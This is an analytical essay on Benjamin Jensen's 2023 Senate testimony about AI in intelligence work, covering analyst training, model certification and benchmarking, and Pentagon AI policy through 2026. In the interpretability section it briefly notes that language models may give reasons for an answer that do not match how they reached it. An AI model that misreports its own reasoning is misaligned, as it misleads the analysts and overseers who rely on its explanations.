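# Benjamin Jensen's 2023 Senate testimony on artificial intelligence and intelligence work

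## The hearing, the witness and his main claim

On 19 September 2023 the political scientist Benjamin Jensen testified on artificial intelligence (AI) and national security before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, which oversees the United States' intelligence agencies. Jensen worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a research institute in Washington, and at Marine Corps University. He told the senators that he would say less about "the threat outside" than about "how I think we could get it wrong", according to the committee's printed transcript, *Advancing Intelligence in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). He said the main danger came from untrained people, slow bureaucracy and poor data rather than weak algorithms.

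Mark Warner, a Democrat from Virginia, chaired the hearing (S. Hrg. 118-118), and Marco Rubio, a Republican from Florida, was vice chairman. It lasted a little more than two hours, and fourteen senators attended. The committee does most of its work in private, and the news outlet Axios called the session a "rare open hearing". Two other witnesses testified with Jensen: Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, and Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University who studies Chinese technology.

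### What worried the senators

Warner pointed out that American intelligence agencies had used machine learning long before the public heard of it. But now, in his view, anyone could obtain very capable systems. American companies were publishing some of them outright, and foreign governments could use them for military and intelligence purposes. Warner also doubted that systems prone to "hallucinate", or produce false statements as fluently as true ones, were fit for intelligence work, where a mistake can mislead a president. He feared that deepfakes (realistic fake images, recordings and videos generated by AI) threatened elections and financial markets. He said Congress had failed to regulate social media in time and should not repeat the error.

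Rubio questioned whether the United States could safely limit its own use of AI if an enemy let an "AI general" make decisions at machine speed. He also described an authoritarian government going to war because its own flawed system had indicated that the moment was right.

Most of this concerns what other people might do with AI. Jensen agreed that the dangers were real but asked the committee to look at its own agencies first.

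### Models and language models

A conventional program follows rules a programmer wrote. In machine learning, developers give a program many examples, and the program adjusts its internal numbers, called weights, until its outputs fit the examples. The resulting program, called a model, has learned patterns from the data and uses them to classify, predict or generate. For example, a model might sort satellite photographs by whether they show a missile launcher.

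LeCun (2023), in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, explained that developers train a large language model (LLM) "to fill in the blanks" in text. Through this training, the model forms an internal representation of meaning, style and syntax, and can then predict the next words of a passage. It answers questions and writes essays by repeating that prediction, and recent systems also carry out tasks. LeCun added that LLMs had "limited abilities to reason", a judgement on the systems of 2023 that later ones have made outdated.

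Jensen gave the senators the same account in plainer words, saying that an LLM predicts how a sentence will finish and that "there's no magic there." This matters to his argument because a model's output is an inference from past examples. Its worth depends on how well those examples match the case at hand, and someone has to be able to judge the match.

### Who Jensen is

In 2023 Jensen was a senior fellow at CSIS and a professor at Marine Corps University's School of Advanced Warfighting. CSIS now lists him as director of its Futures Lab, which builds AI into wargames and scenario exercises. He is also an Army Reserve officer who has commanded units from platoon to battalion, and he told the committee that he had spent 20 years in uniform. Earlier he was senior research director of the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to develop a national cyberspace strategy. At the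 hearing, Senator Angus King thanked him for that work and said that the government had carried out about 70 per cent of the commission's recommendations.

Much of the testimony drew on Jensen's research into how armed forces adopt new technology. The first work cited in his written statement, *Addressing the National Security Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is *Information in War* (2022), a book on military innovation and AI that he wrote with Scott Cuomo and Christopher Whyte. He spoke for himself; according to the cover page, neither CSIS nor Marine Corps University takes policy positions.

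Jensen had watched officers use language models in his own classroom, which few witnesses before Congress could have claimed in 2023. But his two employers provide the remedies he favours, better training and more wargames, so he may have an interest in recommending them.

### The argument

Jensen starts from the premise that AI will be indispensable. He wrote that a general or spy without a model is like a "blind man in a bar fight". He therefore calls AI a "critical capability", by which he means the ability to compete and wage war at machine speed, directed by human judgment.

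In his written statement, Jensen says that capability depends on rank-and-file staff who understand basic data science and coding, a smaller bureaucracy that is open to experiment, and reliable access to data centres where agencies can keep training and updating their models. Trained staff can tell when to trust a model and when to overrule it. An organisation open to experiment lets them act on that judgment and change the model when it fails. Data and computing power let agencies keep the model current as the adversary changes.

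Jensen argued that American agencies fall short on every count. In his written testimony, he concluded that new AI tools will bring "diminishing returns" unless the agencies retrain their workforce. He was harsher when he spoke to the senators, saying that without people who understand the technology, "it's just a magic box", and buying more of it means "throwing good money after bad".

These claims differ in strength. The stronger one is that AI is close to useless until the people and institutions are ready. Warner's opening remarks count against it, because he credited AI with helping the intelligence community in signal processing, sensing and machine translation, and the agencies had achieved this with the workforce and bureaucracy that Jensen criticised. The weaker claim is that unprepared agencies get much less from AI than they could, and that the shortfall grows as models take on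 harder judgments. Warner's examples don't contradict this claim, and it is enough to support Jensen's policy advice.

The comparison with algorithms is harder to establish. Jensen gave no figures for how often agencies fail because of their staff and how often because of their models. He relied mainly on three imagined scenes: an analyst who disagrees with a model and cannot say why, a replay of the Cuban Missile Crisis in 2030, and a hunt for mobile missile launchers in which the enemy has tampered with the data. Such scenes can illustrate how a failure could happen but cannot establish that it is the most likely one.

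For months the leading developers had talked as if scale, meaning the size of models and their training data, would decide who won. Warner asked Jensen what would decide it if scale did not. "The people," Jensen replied. He said the senators were worrying about guardrails when he was not sure they had "the railroad engineers to get the train out the station". He thought scale mattered because larger collections of data make an adversary's manipulation easier to detect, but that a large collection was of little use to people who did not know what they were doing.

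Jensen also wrote that rivals have the same difficulty: the Chinese army struggles to integrate and keep the college students it recruits, and Russian technology workers left their country rather than fight in Ukraine. But the knowledge needed to retrain soldiers and spies is available to everyone, including groups that are not states. Whoever reorganises first could gain an advantage that lasts a generation. He was therefore optimistic at the end of the speech, telling the committee that "the future is ours to lose".

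### The military vocabulary

In his spoken testimony, Jensen used a term from military planning to make this claim, calling people, bureaucracy and data the "often-invisible center of gravity behind any technology". The term goes back to Carl von Clausewitz, the Prussian officer who wrote *On War* in the 1820s. The standard English translation defines a center of gravity as "the hub of all power and movement, on which everything depends". Strange and Iron (2004) argue in *Center of Gravity* that "hub" is the translators' word and that Clausewitz meant an enemy's main strength, typically an army that can strike a heavy blow.

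The companion terms come from closer to Jensen's workplace. Joseph Strange, a professor at the Marine Corps War College, developed them in *Centers of gravity & critical vulnerabilities* (1996), a monograph that Marine Corps University published. In his framework, a center of gravity has critical capabilities, the things it can do that make it dangerous. Those capabilities have critical requirements, the conditions and resources they need to work. A requirement that an opponent can attack is a critical vulnerability.

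Echevarria (2012), in *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity Legacy*, illustrates the chain with an armoured force. Its capability is striking power, its requirement is a line of communication, and its vulnerability is a badly defended transport network. Marine Corps University's teaching page *3-17 COG Example* uses the Gulf War of 1991. Saddam Hussein was Iraq's center of gravity, and his hold on the country depended on speaking to its people, so the coalition attacked television transmitters and telephone lines.

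Jensen cites neither Clausewitz nor Strange, but his terms match Strange's, and he uses them loosely. In his written statement, he first places the center of gravity in people, bureaucracy and data infrastructure, then one paragraph later treats much the same things as critical requirements of AI. The Marine Corps Gazette's *Forging the Center of Gravity* (2020) explains how Marine planners separate the two. Whatever performs the decisive action is the center of gravity, and whatever the performer uses is a requirement. By that test, an analyst might be a center of gravity, but a data centre would not.

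A rival reading of Clausewitz suits Jensen better. Echevarria, in *Clausewitz's Center of Gravity*, takes "center of gravity" to mean a focal point, the one element that holds a whole system together. Jensen's three factors do something similar, because they connect a model to the person who must decide. But Echevarria warns that military doctrine has relied too heavily on the concept, and Mitchell (2026), in *Can Clausewitz's "Center of Gravity" Survive the Digital Age?*, would have planners stop looking for a single center altogether. Mitchell would still have them study critical requirements and vulnerabilities, and this part of the concept is of some use in Jensen's testimony.

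In Strange's framework, gaps such as untrained staff or unconnected databases are places where an opponent can strike, whereas a manager would think of them as lost efficiency. Jensen accordingly expects data centres to become targets for cyber operations and physical attack. But using the framework's terms does not show that he has picked the right requirements.

### Ding on spreading a technology

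Ding (2023) came to a similar emphasis from economic history. *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI* distinguishes a country's ability to produce a technology first (innovation capacity) from its ability to spread that technology through its economy (diffusion capacity). General-purpose technologies such as electricity and computers raise productivity only after a great many firms adopt them, which takes decades. Yet analysts tend to count patents, publications and research spending. Ding noted that the committee's 2022 report on protecting American innovation mentioned "innovation" or "crown jewels" more than ten times but never mentioned "diffusion" or "adoption".

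By his measures, China was much better at innovation than at diffusion. He sorted the indicators in the 2020 Global Innovation Index, a United Nations agency's ranking of countries, into those two groups. China's average rank was 13.8 on innovation, close to the United States' 11.9, but 47.2 on diffusion, against 26.9 for the United States. He also counted universities able to train AI engineers and found 29 in China and 159 in the United States. To qualify, a university needed only one researcher who had published one paper at a leading AI conference in 2020–21. The count shows how widely AI research had spread among universities, but it is weak evidence of how many engineers they produce or how good those engineers are.

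Ding's work supports Jensen's general point that having a technology is different from using it well, but it gives less support to his claims about the condition of the intelligence agencies. Ding cautions that his argument mainly concerns economic competition and applies less to military power, where being first may matter more. He adds that an army can be the first to field an advanced system and still be slow to adopt it across its branches, which is essentially Jensen's complaint. But Ding's figures describe whole countries, so they don't measure the skills of intelligence analysts, who are Jensen's concern. The United States could lead the world in AI engineers even if its analysts had never taken a course in statistics.

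The two also differed on urgency. Ding advised the senators to "keep calm" about China, whose language models then lagged well behind American ones. That gap has since narrowed. He said that, as far as he knew, no leading military was yet using the newest civilian advances at scale, so there was time to work out the rules. Jensen saw more reason to hurry because he thought the first side to overhaul how its soldiers and analysts work could gain a lasting advantage.

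### LeCun on open models

LeCun spoke about who should have access to the models themselves. He wanted developers to publish the weights of the basic models on which other products are built, so that anyone could download, study and alter them. He compared these models to the infrastructure of the internet, which runs largely on open-source software. He argued that openness lets more people find and fix faults, gives small firms and universities tools they could not build themselves, and helps American research move faster than its rivals'. He did not want every model to be open, and he told Senator Jon Ossoff that the law should neither require open release nor regulate it out of existence. Meta had an interest in the question because it had just released its Llama 2 model, but LeCun also described the precautions it took. Testers spent thousands of hours trying to make the model produce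 dangerous content, and outside hackers tested it at DEF CON, a security conference.

The case for openness reminded Warner of the social media companies, which had also promised to democratise access and left the guardrails for later. Ding was also doubtful, at least about the most powerful models. He accepted openness for basic architecture but preferred that developers offer models like ChatGPT through an application programming interface (API). Users then send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers, and the developer can refuse some requests. Ding told the committee that this was why Chinese developers could not use ChatGPT.

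Jensen took no firm side on releasing models openly, although he disputed LeCun's view that the LLMs of the day were too unreliable for defence work. But whether models are open affects his thesis. If open base models become the common platform, an American analyst and a Chinese one may start from the same software and will differ in their training, the freedom their superiors allow them and the data they can reach. If the strongest models stay behind an API, a rival with excellent staff may still lack access to them, and the algorithm matters more than Jensen allowed.

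## Training analysts and certifying AI models

Jensen began his argument about people by describing a hypothetical analyst who works with an AI model and watches for Chinese military hacking. The model flags signs of new malware (software written to damage or spy on computers) aimed at critical U.S. infrastructure. The analyst disagrees but cannot explain why. In his written statement, Jensen compared this analyst to a lawyer who never went to law school.

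### The malware warning

An analyst who knows some statistics could start with how rare malware is. In an invented example, a model catches 99 per cent of malicious files and wrongly flags 1 per cent of harmless ones. If one file in a thousand is malicious, a scan of a million files produces 990 correct warnings and 9,990 false ones, so only about 9 per cent of the warnings are right. If one file in ten is malicious, about 92 per cent are right. The analyst can use this calculation to turn a hunch into a claim that colleagues can check, namely that malware is too rare on this network for a single warning to be reliable.

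The analyst might also question who wrote the file. The model may have matched it to code that Chinese units had used before. That match would be weak evidence of authorship, because criminals and other governments copy code. Jensen told the senators that analysts did not know how to balance human judgement and intuition with causal inference, the methods for working out what caused an observed pattern.

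Jensen blamed analysts' training. He wrote that analytic tradecraft, the methods analysts use to reach judgements and state their confidence in them, focuses more on single cases than on statistical patterns, as does officers' education. As a result, people who find technology mysterious treat a model's outputs as "either sacred or evil". Analysts who accept every output repeat the model's mistakes in their reports, while those who reject every output gain nothing from it. Jensen expected diminishing returns from adding more models because they would help neither group.

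Jensen cited no survey of analysts or their courses to support this. The agencies' own standard for analysis, Intelligence Community Directive 203, already ties words to probabilities, with "likely" meaning 55 to 80 per cent. Still, an analyst can pick the right word without knowing how to get from a model's error rates to a probability. Case studies also have value. Jensen himself wrote that crises are outliers and therefore hard to analyse statistically, so an analyst who knew only trends would be weakest in a crisis, when the stakes are highest.

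### Accuracy and interpretability

Jensen also complained that the agencies hardly discuss the trade-off between a model's accuracy and its interpretability, meaning how well a person can follow the steps from input to output. A short list of if-then rules is easy to follow but may miss subtle patterns that a neural network with billions of weights can find. But nobody can tell from the weights why the network produced a given output. In the malware example, the agency might have to choose between a warning that the analyst can question and one that is more often right.

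Jensen's source for the trade-off was a 2021 tutorial on the website Towards Data Science. The trade-off does not always hold. In 2019 the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in *Nature Machine Intelligence* that simple models often match complex ones when the data consist of meaningful, well-organised measurements. One of her examples was a short set of rules, based on age, sex and criminal record, that predicted rearrest about as well as a proprietary scoring system used by American courts. Complex models have a clearer advantage on raw images, sound and text.

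An agency should try a simple model first. A few recorded facts about a file's behaviour might be enough to identify malware, whereas searching satellite photographs will probably need a neural network. Language models complicate the choice because the reasons they give for an answer may not match the process that produced it.

### Wyden's objection

Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, doubted that agencies could realistically require analysts to know advanced computer science. He still thought Jensen had found a serious problem, and asked what would happen if agencies circulated analysis from "processes that nobody understands".

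Jensen replied that the agencies could not afford a computer science PhD for every analyst and did not need one. He said analysts needed the basics of reasoning and causal inference, and suggested imagining how Aristotle would have taught Alexander the Great to interpret a model. Earlier he had told Warner that people who work with language models should learn to "think like Socrates", because users who ask poor questions will only get confirmation of what they already believe.

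This was less demanding than the data science and coding he had asked for in his written statement, but it may not be enough for his own example. Socratic questioning would lead the analyst to ask how often the model is wrong, but turning the answer into a probability takes some arithmetic. Agencies could teach the arithmetic in a short course, and specialists could do the harder work of examining the model. Jensen did not say how he would divide the work between analysts and specialists, or tell Wyden what the consequences of unexplained analysis would be.

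### The disagreement with LeCun

Near the end of the hearing, LeCun said LLMs were "just too unreliable at this time" for the uses Jensen had in mind. He said they could not plan and could only retrieve and adapt plans from their training data, which he considered closer to memory. Machines could plan only in games such as poker, Go and Diplomacy, he said. He expected systems that can plan in the real world "over the next decade, probably", and thought they would be very different from LLMs.

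Jensen called this the panel's "first major disagreement". He did not dispute that LLMs mostly retrieve, but argued that retrieval and dialogue are valuable because much of military planning and intelligence analysis consists of working out what the problem is. He had watched an officer in his classroom use a model to draft a Commander's Intent, a commander's statement of an operation's purpose. The officer could compare wordings from across military history while remaining responsible for the final text.

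LeCun's judgement about planning is out of date. As of late 2026, agents built on language models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. To do this, they must divide a goal into steps, check intermediate results and change course when something fails.

A model's reliability is harder to establish in intelligence work than in programming, because software comes with tests. Mathematical proofs can also be checked, and *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (Taylor, 2026) describes new results from an OpenAI system whose proofs others could verify independently. An assessment of what a foreign leader intends has no such test, and the answer may come years later or never. Success at programming is therefore weak evidence that a model can make sound intelligence judgements.

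Jensen's modest use of LLMs has held up better. An officer who asks for ideas can easily discard the bad ones. But an invented fact can do harm when the officer uses a model for retrieval, for example if it supplies a historical precedent that never happened. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) reports that leading models gave false answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions on HalluLens, a hallucination benchmark. HalluLens dates from 2025, so newer models may do better, but the wide range is a reason to test each model on its intended task.

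The American military has meanwhile used AI for much more than drafting. Kane and Chaudhry report that in the 2026 campaign against Iran, Central Command used Anthropic's Claude, through a targeting platform called Maven, to generate and rank about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. This shows that commanders found an LLM useful in war, which LeCun had thought premature, but not how many of the targets were correct.

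### The workforce since 2023

Three years after the hearing, Kane and Chaudhry described a shortage much like the one Jensen had warned of. They wrote that the Pentagon lacked machine learning engineers, contracting officers who could buy AI priced by usage, and operators trained to catch a model's fluent but false statements. An engineer can wait most of a year for a security clearance before starting meaningful work. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered a reserve corps of outside technical experts, but Congress had not yet funded it. Chaudhry works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of AI. The article concerns the armed forces, so it is only indirect evidence about civilian intelligence agencies.

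The article also bears on Jensen's claim that untrained people treat outputs as sacred. In 2003, American Patriot air defence batteries shot down a British and an American aircraft over Iraq, killing three aircrew. The batteries ran largely on automatic, and crews had grown used to trusting them. A Defense Science Board task force later found that when the system's assumptions failed, operators had no way to question the sensor data. Better-trained crews would have had the same problem, because the limitation was in the equipment.

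Reviewers also need time. According to an investigation by +972 Magazine, Israeli officers spent about 20 seconds on each person whom a system called Lavender had marked as a suspected militant in Gaza, although they put its error rate at 10 per cent. The Israeli military disputes parts of the report. If the report is accurate, a course in statistics would have made little difference, because nobody can weigh evidence for a killing in 20 seconds. Jensen is right to stress training, but reviewers also need access to the underlying evidence and superiors who let them slow down.

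Language models make the problem worse because they write arguments as well as issue warnings. A model that suggests hypotheses and drafts the assessment has shaped the analyst's thinking before any review begins. If it also takes over the drafting that junior analysts used to do with their mentors, those analysts may never develop the judgement to correct the model.

### One throat to choke

Wyden first asked LeCun who would be responsible if AI led an agency to spy on an American unlawfully. LeCun said the question was outside his expertise. Wyden then asked Jensen who would be accountable when an analysis was wrong, and Jensen replied that "you still need one throat to choke", a phrase he credited to Senator King.

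Jensen proposed AI assurance, in which people would test a model, certify it for a stated use and be accountable for the certification. The certifier would determine which data and questions the model suited and attach a level of confidence. He expected this to create entirely new jobs, as had happened in finance. In 2011, American bank supervisors issued guidance telling banks to have people independent of a model's developers challenge it before relying on it.

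A certificate would answer only part of Wyden's question. Suppose a certifier correctly finds that nine in ten of the malware model's warnings are right, and an analyst acts on a wrong one. The analyst's report would be wrong even though the certifier did the job properly and the analyst used an approved tool. The agency would still have to decide who answers for the judgement. The certifier is responsible for the model's error rate, and the analyst and the analyst's managers are responsible for how they use the model, although Jensen's phrase suggests a single responsible person. Jensen also did not address unlawful surveillance, where a model's accuracy would be no defence.

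Warner then asked whether the public should trust AI companies to do all the testing themselves. Ding said no, and suggested that laboratories let outside researchers study a model at several stages of its training. LeCun said regulators already check products such as driver assistance and medical image analysis. Jensen proposed something like the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether drugs and many medical devices may be sold in the United States. The AI agency would decide what developers must report, then inspect and certify their products. Jensen said he did not usually like new bureaucracies, so the job might go to an existing body such as the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). He thought the details would take a generation to work out.

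King asked the witnesses to name perhaps four problems that Congress should address, and Jensen promised to "get back to" him and the committee. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence printed follow-up answers only from Meta, dated 12 January 2024, but Jensen may have replied privately.

### Certifying a model that changes

Certification is hard to combine with the permissive policies and constant updating that Jensen also wanted. He praised Ukrainian teams for retraining models in the field without waiting for government certification. Recertifying a model after every update would sacrifice the speed he valued, but without recertification, the certificate would soon describe an outdated version of the model.

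The FDA has a partial answer in the "predetermined change control plan", which Congress has allowed manufacturers to submit along with a device since December 2022. Under the FDA's guidance, a plan for an AI device should describe the planned changes, explain how the manufacturer will make and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the agency authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application, though a change outside the plan may need one.

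An intelligence agency could do the same with a model that looks for missile launchers. The certifier would approve weekly retraining on new photographs, on condition that staff test every version on images the model has never seen and keep the old version if the new one does worse. Someone would also have to keep the test images current, because in a crisis an updated model might pass a test that no longer resembles what the enemy is doing.

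A general-purpose language model fits the scheme less well. The FDA judges a device by its intended use, but an analyst may use the same LLM to translate a document and to estimate an enemy's intentions. The developer may also replace the model every few months for reasons unrelated to intelligence work. An agency could certify the model for particular tasks and retest it on them at each update. This would be slower than Jensen wanted, but it matches his idea of certifying a model for a certain set of questions.

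Kane and Chaudhry propose easing the conflict another way, by separating security accreditation, which checks whether software endangers the network it runs on, from capability evaluation, which checks whether it does what the seller promises. Accreditation can take 12 to 18 months, so they would let agencies use rapidly updated models under provisional approval while staff monitor them, but they would not relax the capability evaluation. This is probably also the best reading of Jensen's position, since an agency can cut paperwork without giving up evidence that a model works.

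The Pentagon has moved faster to clear AI models for use than to test them. Its strategy of January 2026 requires it to adopt leading models within 30 days of release, and a new board can waive many rules on testing, contracting and hiring. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had already cut the staff of the main operational testing office roughly in half in May 2025. The June 2026 memorandum made assurance one of its four pillars but named no office to carry it out. Congress had authorised a testing sandbox, an evaluation team and a committee to assign accountability, but Kane and Chaudhry found in August that all three were overdue, and there was still no single official to hold accountable.

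In 2024 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps found that Maven identified objects correctly 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. The system may have improved a great deal since then, but the Pentagon has no independent benchmark to check whether it has.

### From certificates to benchmarks

Jensen's later work puts less weight on a central regulator. In *Why Tocqueville Would Embrace AI Benchmarking*, Jensen and Reynolds (2025) propose that independent groups test models on the tasks of particular fields. They draw on Alexis de Tocqueville, the French writer who admired the voluntary associations of 1830s America. The idea suits Jensen's dislike of bureaucracy, but these groups would lack the FDA's power to keep a product off the market. Their results would matter mainly if customers such as the Pentagon refused to buy models that did badly.

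In December 2025 Jensen and his colleague Yasir Atalan applied the idea to defence in CSIS's *The Pentagon's AI Problem Isn't Algorithms, It's Evaluation*. They counted 8,208 benchmarking studies of language models in 2025, up from 54 in 2022. Only about 2 per cent concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks and biosecurity. Jensen and Atalan warned that military spending on AI would bring diminishing returns without better tests, much as Jensen had said in 2023 about retraining.

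Their proposed Defense Benchmarking Suite would test models in wargames and other settings with poor information and active opponents, using standards shared by the military, laboratories and sellers. Its most useful element is the uplift study, in which people do the same task with and without AI. For the malware example, researchers could give two groups of analysts the same files, let only one group use the model, and count each group's mistakes. A third group, given the model and a course in statistics, would directly test Jensen's 2023 claim about training.

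Benchmarks also have weaknesses. The position paper *Benchmarking Is Broken* points to data contamination, where the test questions are already in a model's training data, and to developers who report only their best results. Jensen and Atalan want an active repository and would open some of their measures to outside researchers. Publishing the questions would risk contamination, but keeping them secret would make the scores harder to challenge. A defence suite would probably need to publish its methods and hide its questions.

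CSIS published another commentary by Jensen and Atalan, *Don't Slow Down AI Development—Speed Up Benchmarking*, on 17 September 2026, at the height of the debate over a slowdown. Three days earlier, the Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) had assessed new commitments from the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. A government could pursue both slower development and faster testing, which the commentary's title presents as alternatives, and slower releases would give testers more time.

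Part of what Jensen suggested in 2023 now exists inside NIST. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests leading models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In May 2026 it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, adding to those with OpenAI and Anthropic, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. CAISI does not license models the way the FDA licenses drugs. Taylor, who established the center and now runs an AI company, argues that the ability to check AI systems is falling further behind what they can do. The think tank IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year.

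Major developers have also agreed to give private evaluators access, and Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the evaluators' results useful. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that six staff of the nonprofit evaluator METR had access similar to that of employees, and OpenAI announced agreements with four outside assessors the following month. These evaluators mainly examine whether a company's models and safeguards are safe. An agency still has to test for itself whether a model can recognise Chinese malware on the agency's network.

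## Updating models, sharing data and guarding against deception

In his written statement, Jensen based his case against bureaucracy on the need to update models quickly. A model that passes an agency's tests in March may fail them in June because the enemy has changed its behaviour. Jensen wrote that in a crisis, opponents shift their tactics and both sides act outside the norm, so analysts must keep feeding a model new data and adjusting its weights. "The speed of update will dictate the terms of advantage," he wrote. He wanted a smaller bureaucracy that experiments instead of a "labyrinth of middle managers".

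### How a model goes stale

Suppose analysts train a model to find missile launchers using photographs of long trucks under camouflage nets. After losing some launchers, the enemy hides the rest inside cargo containers, and the model misses them. To fix the model, someone has to notice the misses, collect and label pictures of the new disguise, retrain the model, test it and send it to its users. An office that withholds data or delays an approval can hold up any of these steps.

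How fast an agency needs to update its models depends on how fast the enemy adapts. In an invented example, the enemy changes its disguise every 30 days. If an update takes 40 days, the enemy has already dropped the disguise that the new version was built to detect. If it takes 10 days, the model is current for 20 days in every 30. Cutting the update time to five days keeps the model current for only five more days per cycle and leaves less time for testing. Jensen's argument is therefore strongest for an agency that is slower than its opponent, and weaker as a general rule that faster is better.

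Jensen acknowledged the expense, telling Senator Mike Rounds, a Republican from South Dakota, that an agency would need pictures of every tank at every time of day and from every angle, which means collecting intelligence constantly.

### The evidence from Ukraine

Jensen's main example was Delta, a Ukrainian system that combines reports from drones, satellites and people on the ground in one digital map. Civilian engineers, non-profits and soldiers built it and kept improving it during the war. Jensen wrote that they moved fast because they were "willing to experiment and fail", and cited two press reports, from the Guardian and the Kyiv Independent. At the hearing he added that non-profits and technology workers had used drone footage to retrain image-recognition models and then redirected attacks.

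Delta is better evidence for sharing data than for updating models, because a shared map is useful even without a model. The drone footage better supports Jensen's argument for updating models, but he did not say how often the teams retrained them or how much their accuracy improved. Ukrainian soldiers can also see within hours whether a new version of a model works, while few intelligence analysts get feedback that quickly.

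Rounds had asked about loitering munitions, drones that circle an area until they find a target and then dive into it. He believed that Azerbaijan had used AI in such weapons against Armenia in 2020. Ding replied that, to the best of his knowledge, the weapons did not use cutting-edge deep learning, the neural-network methods behind the recent civilian advances. He said they counted as AI only "if you define the term very, very loosely", according to the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's transcript. Ding had a point about 2020, because the Harop, an Israeli munition that Azerbaijan used, homes in on radar signals or follows the commands of an operator watching through its camera. But Jensen was talking about software that interprets drone footage, so both men could have been right.

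Since then, developers have begun running neural networks on the drones themselves. Russian jamming often cuts the radio link just before a drone reaches its target. In response, Ukrainian companies added small onboard computers that lock on to a target the operator has chosen and steer the drone over the last stretch by camera. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in March 2025 that autonomous navigation had raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 per cent to about 70–80 per cent. She also found that Ukrainian developers favoured small models trained on small datasets, which they can retrain quickly and run on cheap chips.

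In July 2025 the company Auterion announced that it would send Ukraine 33,000 guidance kits under a Pentagon contract. That was enough for fewer than one in a hundred of the about 4.5 million small attack drones Ukraine planned to buy that year, although other firms also made kits. Ding's description of the weapons was out of date by then, but his expectation that armies would adopt the technology slowly had proved more accurate.

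### Speed at the Pentagon

In its January 2026 strategy, the Department of War (a second name for the Defense Department since September 2025) sets the goal of "pushing updates faster than the enemy can adapt" (Department of War, 2026). Jensen had already written almost the same thing, but the strategy does not cite him. The department also accepts that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment".

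The strategy's rule that leading commercial models must be in use within 30 days of release would not solve the launcher problem. A new general-purpose model may be better at most tasks but still lack data on a disguise first used last week. The strategy's call for field experiments with feedback "within days not years" is closer to Jensen's idea.

The Pentagon had also moved the office responsible for this work, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO), under its research and engineering branch in August 2025. The office had been that branch's equal since its creation in 2021. In *Is the Pentagon Slowing Artificial Intelligence Adoption?*, Plumb and Horowitz (2025) argued that the military would take the move as a sign that AI was still a research project, and that it would push AI plans through slower budget and administrative channels. Pentagon officials had told reporters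 that the move would produce a uniform "AI-first push" without extra layers of review. Plumb used to run the office, which gave her a stake in its standing but also direct experience of how it worked.

To support their case, Plumb and Horowitz cite a programme that links sensors and commanders across the armed forces. Under the CDAO, the heavily criticised programme produced a basic working version in 18 months and was in global use six months later. Congress was less satisfied and restricted the programme's funds until the Pentagon supplied a way to measure its progress, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026).

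The January strategy then gave the CDAO more power over other offices' data, so it kept some influence after the move. It is less clear whether the armed forces now learn faster. In its *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027*, the Senate Appropriations Committee still complained of the "slow and incomplete application of lessons from modern battlefields" to training and doctrine. Jensen had asked in 2023 whether American organisations had Ukraine's culture of experimentation, and the committee's complaint three years later suggests that they mostly did not.

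### Data that agencies cannot combine

Senator Martin Heinrich, a Democrat from New Mexico, asked Jensen how the United States should use the government's own data. "First, make them actually interoperable," Jensen replied. Interoperable data use common formats, so different agencies and systems can combine them. One agency might record a launcher's position in latitude and longitude and use Greenwich time, while another uses a military grid and local time and calls the launcher a "heavy truck". Someone must reconcile the two sets of records before a model can be trained on both.

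Jensen also blamed "random officials, each exerting authority they don't have" for blocking the exchange of data, and he wanted Congress to hold them to account. He said that because the intelligence community buys its sensors, its contracts could require every vendor to deliver data in standard formats. He thought people neglected the issue because it was boring, while Heinrich thought it was probably the most fundamental one.

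Jensen's written statement said that a larger and more diverse dataset helps because it can be analysed in thousands of dimensions. Each new kind of measurement adds a dimension, but more examples of the same kind do not. For example, a million more photographs of trucks would add no dimensions, while radar and heat readings of the same trucks would let the model detect that a wooden decoy launcher is cold.

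Standard contracts would fix the file formats, but officials could still refuse to share data, and some refusals are justified. In 2010 Chelsea Manning, an Army intelligence analyst, copied about 250,000 diplomatic cables that the government had put on a widely shared network after the attacks of September 2001. In April 2023, five months before Jensen testified, the FBI arrested Jack Teixeira, an Air National Guardsman who had posted secret documents online. An official who shares too much may cause a serious leak like these, but one who shares too little is rarely blamed when a model performs badly. Jensen did not discuss this imbalance, which changing file formats would not remove.

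### What the Pentagon and Congress have done

The January strategy deals with both problems. It gave military departments 30 days to deliver catalogues of their data and told the intelligence under secretary to make similar arrangements for intelligence data. The CDAO may order the release of Pentagon data to cleared users with a valid purpose, and anyone who refuses its request must justify the refusal within seven days. Programme managers must also buy AI systems whose parts other companies can connect to or replace. But the Pentagon had already required the catalogues in a May 2021 memorandum. It had to repeat the order almost five years later, which supports Jensen's complaint about officials and is a reason to doubt that another order will be enough.

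In December 2025, Congress passed the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), which contains that year's Intelligence Authorization Act. The act gives the intelligence community's chief information officer until 18 December 2026 to identify AI systems that several agencies could reuse. The agencies must then adopt policies to promote sharing the code and weights of those systems. They will also receive sample contract terms that favour interoperable AI products.

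This is weaker than what Jensen proposed, which was binding formats for the data that sensors produce. Agency heads need only consider the sample terms, and the preference covers AI products, not sensor data. A separate provision created a Pentagon working group on data ontology, an agreed vocabulary for things and the relations between them. The group might settle whether a vehicle is a "launcher" or a "heavy truck", but only for the Pentagon.

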